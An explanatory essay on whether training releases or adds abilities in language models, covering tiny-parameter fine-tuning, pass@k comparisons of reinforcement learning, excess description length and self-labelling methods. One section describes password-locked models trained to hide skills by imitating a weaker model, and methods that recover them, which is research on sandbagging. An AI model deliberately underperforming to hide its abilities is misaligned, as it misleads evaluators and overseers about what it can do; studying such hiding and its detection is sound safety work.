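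Scaffolding can also hide a surprising amount of capability. The newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC series on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its view. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the score to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. Kirgis and colleagues reduced this risk by using two different scaffolds, though both were general-purpose and neither had been optimised for research.

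They also had only five runs, including two pilots. An agent that made good research choices in one run out of ten would have a 59% chance of making none in five independent runs. More runs would reveal such an unreliable skill, and training on research decisions would help reveal one that prompts fail to bring out. The commentary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise treats it as an open question how quickly targeted training and better scaffolding could overcome the failures.

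The most promising sign of unused judgment comes from the AI reviewers of the agents' drafts. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews raised many of the human experts' main objections, such as that one agent had hand-picked convenient examples. But these objections appeared among many minor complaints, and the agents added caveats when they needed to rethink the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than producing it, in which case developers could use the reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. Because both papers were bad, they could not tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A simple way to find out would be to give it the human authors' papers too.

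## How little training can release a hidden skill

If the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote much better papers after being trained on thousands of research decisions, the training might have created their judgment or brought out judgment they already had. One way to tell is by how much training it took. A woman who chats fluently in Portuguese after a five-minute lesson must have learned the language earlier, even if her colleagues have never heard her speak it. In the same way, if a tiny amount of training greatly improves a model, that training was too little to teach the skill, so the model must already have had most of it.

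The argument depends on what "tiny" means. Training can change very few of a model's weights and still require a huge number of graded attempts, or it can use a single example and still adjust every weight.

### Training a handful of numbers

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) treats elicitation as fine-tuning under an information limit. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's billions of parameters, but the researchers let training adjust only a few, chosen at random. Because each parameter can store a limited amount of information, this limits how much training can add to the model.

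Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For example, if a model scored 30% before full fine-tuning and 70% after, training 10 to 100 parameters would raise its score to 50% at most. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across subject areas, task formats, model families and sizes, and in reasoning models.

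The paper proposes that the trained parameters help the model access knowledge it already has. If so, a task that needs far more trained parameters than usual may be one the model has to learn from scratch. The paper presents this only as a potential way to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it. Its parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of which parameters to train might require fewer.

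*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random patterns of change to the model's weight matrices in advance, and training decides only how much of each pattern to apply. With 13 patterns, the model learns just 13 numbers, although each one shifts weights throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised the score of a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is enough to store a short instruction such as "think step by step" but too little to teach the model arithmetic.

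Some of the GSM8K gain may come from fixing a problem that a different test set-up avoids. In another set of results, which Morris and colleagues took from earlier work, the same untrained model scores 88.2%, and the two starting scores differ by almost as much as the training added. Results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths tests, the model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 produced 87%.

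Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% when training 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training makes the model reproduce a whole example solution, including incidental wording, without indicating which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt was right, and irrelevant differences between attempts tend to cancel out. If this is correct, a small amount of supervised training can fail to release a skill the model has.

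Finding the 13 numbers took 90,000 graded attempts in a single training run, as the model went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each. The small update shows that little new material went into the model, not that the skill was easy to find. Grading that many attempts takes little effort for maths answers but a lot for research plans.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the Llama model that Morris and colleagues tested barely improved when they trained fewer than five parameters. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and only need to change its style, for instance by giving longer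 answers. They warn that the findings may not carry over from maths to fields such as science or creative writing.

### One example, or two tokens

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one maths problem could match training on thousands, and concludes that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model". *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the approach from maths to other disciplines. However, a single problem can supply much more than one piece of information, because the model attempts it repeatedly and gets a score each time.

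If training on one example only releases a skill, it should not help a model that lacks the skill. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this on logical and mathematical tasks and found that it worked only where the model was already well suited to the task. Results also differ with the size of the base model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 restored a substantial part of the reasoning performance of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

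The 7-billion-parameter model may still have had reasoning ability to release. Morris and colleagues got large gains from a model of the same family and size by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. The two experiments may have used different tests, but the contrast fits the Morris team's finding that supervised examples are a poor way to make a small change. Small interventions can therefore give good evidence that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one, since a failure may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong intervention.

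*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that randomly changes a model's weights to make many versions of it, keeps the versions that do best on a task and has them vote on each answer. In large models this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Picking one version out of 1,000 supplies only about ten bits of information, so the model can't learn much from the selection. The paper's explanation is that versions specialised in various tasks are common near the weights of a large pretrained model and very rare near those of a small one. But some of the improvement may come from the voting, since combining several answers often raises accuracy even when the model stays the same.

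In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest, without changing its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, an openly documented model, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". Accuracy on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. A different opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

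The opening did more than make the answers longer. Some other openings made answers about twice as long, but those answers scored below the model's ordinary ones. The "Okay" opening still did better when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability that the model would choose this opening by itself from 14% to 65%.

An opening that contains no mathematics can't teach any, so the model must have learned to reason earlier. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to mid-training, a stage of training on selected text after the main pretraining. Olmo's mid-training text included machine-written reasoning, and 83% of those passages began with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, the researchers repeated a shorter version of mid-training with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2%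 on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

This is a clear but rather unusual case of a latent capability. Developers had already put thousands of worked examples of careful reasoning into the training text, and the opening prompted the model to continue in that style. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B and suggest that its training text may have differed. Research judgment is probably harder to elicit this way, because published papers describe the experiments that worked but seldom record how researchers decided which ideas to drop.

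Two tokens are also not always enough. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), forcing the model to open with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. To recover 90.5%, the researchers replaced about 4% of the base model's token choices with those of the trained model. That is about 200 replacements in a 5,000-token solution, all supplied by a model that has already had the full training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly addresses this concern by showing that such choices tend to fall where the base model is already uncertain, so people can find many of them without a trained model for comparison.

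### Counting the information in bits

Parameters, examples and tokens are all rough measures of how much a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct measure called excess description length (EDL). It starts from how well the model predicts each correct answer just before training on it. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, that answer takes −log₂ p bits to encode. This is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for a probability of one eighth.

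After training on n examples, the researchers add up these costs. They then subtract what n new answers would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the total loss on the training answers, with the loss on each answer yᵢ to question xᵢ calculated using the weights θᵢ₋₁ from just before the model trained on it. L_test(θ*) is the average loss on an unfamiliar answer under the final weights. The difference is the information the model took from the examples and can use on new questions. If the training answers are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, so the EDL is zero on average.

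Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's loss falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1. The first model's loss reaches 0.1 after two examples. Its loss totals 11.8 bits over the training answers and would total 10 bits over 100 new answers, so its EDL is the difference, 1.8 bits. The second model improves steadily over the whole set, so its training loss totals about 55 bits and its EDL is about 45. Both models end up equally good, but the second needed about 25 times as much information. The first probably had the skill already and only had to identify the task.

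Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to explain how one example can be enough. "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. If a model can already produce any of them, training only has to show which kind of reply people want, and a single example may do that. A model that can't add would need many more examples.

As the training set grows, the EDL per example should fall from the start when training elicits a skill, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement, but it may rise at first when training teaches a skill. For example, if a task depends on 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see all 50. The model may not do well on new questions until it has seen most of them.

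The best evidence for the measure comes from experiments that controlled what the model knew beforehand. In one, which Donoway and colleagues preview from a companion paper, first teaching a model one form of multiplication made a later multiplication task look like elicitation and require roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Its tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

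Learning an answer format can look like releasing a hidden skill. If a marking program accepts only answers in the form "The answer is X", a model may score badly until it learns the phrase and then improve abruptly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. In reinforcement learning too, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a much larger effect from formatting than from better reasoning. Fixing the format is still worthwhile for someone who wants a usable model, but the resulting gain in score is weak evidence of how well the model thinks.

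EDL also depends on the training method, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. An inefficient method could produce a high EDL even for a skill the model already has. A large improvement with a low EDL is therefore strong evidence of latent ability, but a high EDL is harder to interpret.

### Recovering skills that researchers hid

In most of these experiments, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the skill without the password. They could measure how much of the skill each method had missed by comparing the model's performance after training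 with its performance when given the password.

The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition-style maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred, even though picking a letter is easier than writing a program. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this may be because a demonstration program contains hundreds of tokens, all typical of a competent programmer, whereas a single letter gives the model little information about how to behave and is easy to memorise. If they are right, each good demonstration of a research plan or essay should be more useful because it is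 long.

Fine-tuning on one part of a task usually recovered the rest. Demonstrations from one branch of maths restored performance in the others, and training on programs could restore hidden skill in maths. This often worked even when the researchers had used different passwords for different subjects. Training on a subject where they had hidden nothing was much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden level, and more of the same demonstrations didn't help. In open-ended work, if a model's hidden judgment is better than that of the people demonstrating the task, their demonstrations could teach it to make their mistakes.

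The researchers also tried methods that need no demonstrations, only a way to tell good answers from bad. In one, the locked model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers and repeated this for 50 rounds, which required 32,000 graded answers. These methods recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. They did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. They recovered nothing when the locked model gave only random output.

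### From hidden skills to skills that nobody has brought out

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than a model whose ability has never been observed. In most of the tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the strong version to do the task well, so the model already had a well-practised skill. A base model trained on a lot of text about research may have learned pieces of good judgment that it has never combined. Its outputs may also contain fewer traces of the skill for reinforcement learning to reward, whereas even the weak models in these experiments had learned to imitate good answers.

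Hiding a skill late in training may also make it easier to recover. In a test on small models trained from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, those that learned to hide part of the skill from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as those that learned to hide it afterwards. Even the models that hid it from the beginning needed fairly few examples, which is reassuring, but the task was nothing like research.

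Every task had an answer that a computer could check. The most open-ended task was to explain the mistake in a program. GPT-4 had inserted the mistake and described it, and a computer compared the model's explanation with that description. No such description exists for the flaws in a research plan.

Researchers could still test research judgment with a small intervention. They could have experts choose the better of two research plans in each of many pairs, fine-tune a model on a few dozen of the choices and test it on new pairs. A large improvement from so few examples would suggest that the model could already recognise what the experts value. But if the experts' choices were effectively random, there would be nothing to learn and EDL would be close to zero, however good the model's judgment was. If all the choices came from one expert with consistent but bad taste, the model might learn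 to predict them as quickly as it would learn to predict a good expert's choices. EDL would measure how easily the model could adopt that expert's preferences, so researchers would need another way to find out whether the plans it preferred led to better research.

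## Does reinforcement learning uncover ability or add it?

Developers normally use far more reinforcement learning than it takes to adjust 13 parameters, so they can't argue that the training was too slight to teach anything. Researchers instead give the starting model many attempts at the problems that the trained model solves. If the starting model ever solves them, they call the effect of training *sharpening*. If it never does in any practical number of attempts, they call the effect *expansion*. This is close to the distinction that Li and Liu draw between elicitation and capability creation.

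The answer affects what to expect on open-ended tasks. If reinforcement learning mostly uncovers ability, its large gains in maths and programming came from ability that base models already had, and models may have similar unused ability in fields where developers have done little of this training. If it mostly adds ability, a model that writes poor research plans may not have learned to write good ones yet.

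### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Researchers could make exactly k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. They get a steadier estimate by making a larger number of attempts and asking how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one:

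pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the model made at the problem, c is the number that were correct, and k is the number the score allows, which can't exceed n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those selections that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is correct. Three of the six possible pairs miss the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Researchers then average the result over all the problems in a test.

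When the probability p of success on each attempt is known, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves each of 100 test problems with probability 0.02 has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. If, after reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 54% but its pass@100 falls to 60%.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
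|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

The curves cross at 46 attempts. In this example, training made the model reliable on 60 problems that it could already solve occasionally, but left it unable to solve the other 40. Crossing curves suggest that something similar happened in a real model, but they don't prove that training added nothing. A trained model could learn to solve ten problems that were beyond the base model, lose thirty others and still fall behind at large k. Researchers have to compare the two models problem by problem to find out whether training added any new abilities.

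### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossings in maths, programming and questions about images. For maths, they took Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared each with a version trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

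Longer training strengthened the contrast. Over 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on unfamiliar competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Problem-by-problem comparisons also showed few problems that only the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, a competition maths test with 30 problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Programming is a useful check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

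Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's range of abilities, whereas distillation from a stronger model can extend it. Their results also show that this training leaves much ability unused. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Luck accounts for some of that gap, but a model can evidently go through a lot of reinforcement learning and still solve many problems only occasionally.

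Training might stay within this range because GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these results, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, all attempts fail 85% of the time on a problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts, and 99% of the time on one it solves in 0.1%.

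Whether a model learns anything new should therefore depend on how often it succeeds during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this in an artificial environment where an agent had to learn to switch to a new action after failing. When enough groups of attempts were likely to include a success with the new action, the agent learned to use it and extended it to other rules. Below that threshold, training only reinforced what the agent already tended to do.

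The lost problems need a different explanation. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers one based on a simplified mathematical model in which problems share strategies. If each strategy suits some problems better than others, favouring the strategies that work most often lowers the probability of those that a few hard problems need. The paper proves that, under this condition, every update that raises pass@1 in the simplified model also lowers the chance of success on some problem.

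### Later evidence for sharpening

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested models on 120 AIME problems, with up to 512 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled one model's pass@1, from 10.3% to 19.8%, but barely changed its pass@256, which went from 61.6% to 61.4%. The hybrid mentioned earlier, a base model that takes a few of its token choices from the trained model, nearly matched the trained model's pass@1 and reached a pass@256 of 67.5%. So it seems possible to get most of the reliability without giving up the base model's variety.

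A smaller experiment in Verma's (2026) *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook, gave a similar result. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 30 maths problems before and after 200 training steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved at pass@64 fell from 20 to 19, a difference that could easily be chance. The ten problems the base model never solved stayed unsolved, which is slightly more informative and led Verma to cancel a longer training run. Verma notes that a very different recipe with much longer training might still expand what the model can do.

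Many of the published crossings could also be chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a statistical test for them and applied it to nine publicly released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one crossing narrowly passed, and it failed once the test allowed for the number of comparisons. The length limit can create or hide a crossing, because base models often run out of room before they reach an answer. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss within 128 attempts.

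Chen Yang also found that the losses were concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. The trained models had settled on a single wrong answer for 2% to 3% of problems, and these problems accounted for the whole loss at large k. Most of the other problems that the base model had solved only once became easier, typically by a factor of two to seven. A crossing can therefore occur even when training helps with most hard problems.

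The more direct evidence for sharpening is that trained models rarely solve problems that their starting models can't. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and maths. New solutions to problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. In physics, 144 problems seemed solvable only by a trained model, but just 3.5% of these held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

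Much of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit, which explained 82% of the change in scores at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On problems where the trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44%, but they reached 80% when Yang let them write up to 64,000. However, all 20 trained models had started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

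Recalling facts is a cleaner test, because a model can't work out an obscure fact that it never learned. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without showing any reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Llama's accuracy rose from 30% to 46% on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Across the models and tests, scores rose by an average of about 27% of their original value. After training, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before, but the gap between the trained and original models had narrowed considerably by 256 attempts.

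The same experiment shows that many failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Of the correct answers that never appeared in 128 attempts before training, the trained models gave 6% to 13% as their first choice. Since training had not included these facts, the models had probably learned them during pretraining. Training only on questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 attempts still produced 83% of the full improvement, because the models occasionally produced correct answers during training, which then reinforced them. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a test so hard that the models scored only about 4% to 5% before training.

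### Where training seems to add ability

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from a more specialised task. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications, or formal statements of what a program should do. The starting model, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% within eight attempts and 96.3% within 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The gap between them narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts would probably narrow it further. Still, the trained model's lead at 256 attempts is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

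Tasks that take several steps might also leave more room for new ability. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director and then search for that person. More attempts won't help much if the agent can search only once in each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed PASS@(k,T), the chance of success in k attempts with at most T rounds of searching in each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it with 64 attempts of up to five rounds.

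Of 100 questions in which the second search depended on the first, the trained model solved 81 and the starting model 77, with five gained and one lost. The trained model's advantage grew with the number of attempts, whereas it would shrink if training had only sharpened existing ability. Still, if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about a fifth of the time. The trained model also gained five and lost one on questions that needed two independent searches, and the combined split of ten to two is harder to attribute to chance. On maths problems without tools, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

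*KARL* (2026), from the data and AI company Databricks, reports larger gains for a search agent built on the openly released model GLM 4.5 Air. One version learned to write reports that combine findings from many biomedical papers. After three rounds of training, the better of its two reports scored higher than the best of the starting model's sixteen. Another version learned to find a person or thing that fits a list of clues. Of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, the trained version solved 37.2% at least some of the time, even though the researchers had left those questions out of its training.

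Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the agent gained a new ability, because a model with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all sixteen 72% of the time. In the 100-problem example above, the trained model is far ahead at 16 attempts even though it hasn't learned to solve any new problems. KARL's training made good answers much more common on unfamiliar questions, but the results can't show whether the starting model would have found the same answers in several hundred attempts.

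Work on reinforcement learning during pretraining has a similar limitation. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that this sharpening occurs because the worked solutions have already shown the model how to solve the training problems, so it has little left to discover through reinforcement learning.

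They stopped at 32 attempts, but many crossings occur later. AuXSpec is also a counterexample to a general rule, since its model expanded after supervised fine-tuning. On harder maths, Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning worked less well until they added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. This led to a much larger gain from reinforcement learning than using a model four times the size did. The result fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on.

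If a model learns nothing from problems on which its every attempt fails, one remedy is to help it with those problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they used up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those problems, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set.

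The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three maths tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 38 previously solvable cases became unsolvable. The worked solutions supplied outside help, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add by itself. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already been trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, yet it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. If the test set-up lowered its score, part of the apparent expansion in ability may have been better elicitation.

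### Lucky guesses

More attempts make a rare ability easier to detect, but they also give a model more chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Guessing favours base models, whose answers tend to vary more. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this reason. That range makes lucky guesses less likely but would miss a crossing at k = 46.

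Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in their models' solutions to the hardest maths problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain their result, though the samples were small.

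*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a version of Pass@K that counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are right. Under this measure, reinforcement learning looks more like a source of new ability, because some of the base model's successes no longer count.

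*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard maths problems, with 192 attempts at each. The starting model found the right answer to 48% of the problems but had valid reasoning for only 16%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 64% and 52%. But the starting model reached 60% and 50% without further training when it was switched to its thinking mode and allowed to write twice as much, so it already had nearly all of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to add.

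Checking thousands of solutions by hand is too slow, so researchers usually have another language model judge the reasoning for CoT-Pass@K. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) put errors into the steps of correct solutions and found that the judges accepted nearly the same share as before. The judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. The reliability of a CoT-Pass@K score therefore depends on the judge, even in maths, where the judge's task is fairly well defined.

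### Ability that nobody can pick out

Suppose a model writes one excellent research plan in every thousand. Its pass@1000 is 63%, but someone still has to find the excellent plan. If an expert needs two hours to assess each plan, checking a thousand takes about a year of full-time work. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness, and the two can differ greatly on open-ended tasks.

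An automatic judge would help, but it has to be extremely accurate when good plans are rare. If one plan in a thousand is excellent, a judge that accepts every excellent plan and 5% of the others would approve the excellent one along with about 50 others. An expert could still read those 51 in a couple of weeks or so. But the judge would be nearly useless as a reward for reinforcement learning, because about 98% of its rewards would go to the wrong plans. Training would mostly teach the model to write the kinds of plans the judge wrongly accepts. If one plan in ten were excellent, about 69% of the rewards would go to excellent plans, and training would have a much better chance of working.

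Voting, which often means taking the model's most frequent answer in maths, doesn't solve the problem either, because it fails when the right answer is rare. Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 attempts improved factual answers only slightly, even where reinforcement learning made a large difference. Voting also isn't possible for research plans or essays, because no two are the same.

KARL addresses this problem for long written answers by having the model read all its attempts and combine them into one. On questions about a company's internal notes, 23.7% of the combined answers were better than any of the five attempts they drew on. The benefit levelled off after about 15 attempts. This shows that a model can make use of several imperfect attempts without an answer key. But those answers were largely collections of facts, and combining facts from five answers is easier than recognising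 which of five research plans has the best idea.

Reporting two scores would therefore be useful for open-ended tasks. A model could write a hundred research plans and choose one, and experts could then grade its choice and a random sample of the rest. If the chosen plan is much better than a typical one, the model has some usable judgment that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. If the choice is no better than average and the experts find several excellent plans in the sample, the model can already write good plans but lacks a way to recognise them.

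## Can a model be trained on its own labels?

A model that can recognise good work could label examples itself and then train on those labels, without a person picking out the good ones. This could help even though the labels come entirely from the model. A model often judges a single example badly because the prompt gives it little idea of the task, and it may judge the same example much better after seeing a few dozen others with sensible labels. The difficulty is getting sensible labels without an expert or an answer key.

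*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that attempts to train a model on its own labels. ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together well according to the pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on them.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM needs a task that can be expressed as claims to label as true or false. In maths, each claim is that a proposed solution to a problem is correct. In a chat task, a claim might be that one response is more helpful than another.

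*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label, put the other labelled claims in the prompt and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms:

P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

Here yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ. Labels score high when they follow a single idea the model understands and low when they follow no pattern. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims about harmlessness. If honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, the model can predict that writing correct code will be labeled more harmless than cheating on its tests. Reversing every label would leave the set equally consistent, but the model would give the reversed labels a lower probability because it learned in pretraining what people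 mean by "harmless".

Mutual predictability alone has a loophole, since labels are very easy to predict if every claim is marked true. ICM therefore subtracts a *consistency penalty*, I, which counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The full score is

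U = αP − I

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Suppose a model labels four claims, which are two rival answers to each of two maths questions. It predicts each correct label with probability 0.9 when it sees the other three labels. If all four claims are marked true instead, it predicts each label with probability 0.95, but each question now has two conflicting answers marked true. The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order, so the penalty is 4.

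| Labels | P | I | U when α = 1 | U when α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| All true | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

With α = 1, the correct labels score much higher than the all-true labels. But Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50, and at that weight the all-true labels would score higher. They found that maximising the score left many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs them directly.

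ICM has to search for labels because 2,000 claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. At each step it picks another claim, usually one related to those already labelled, and adds the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. It can also revisit labelled claims to correct early mistakes.

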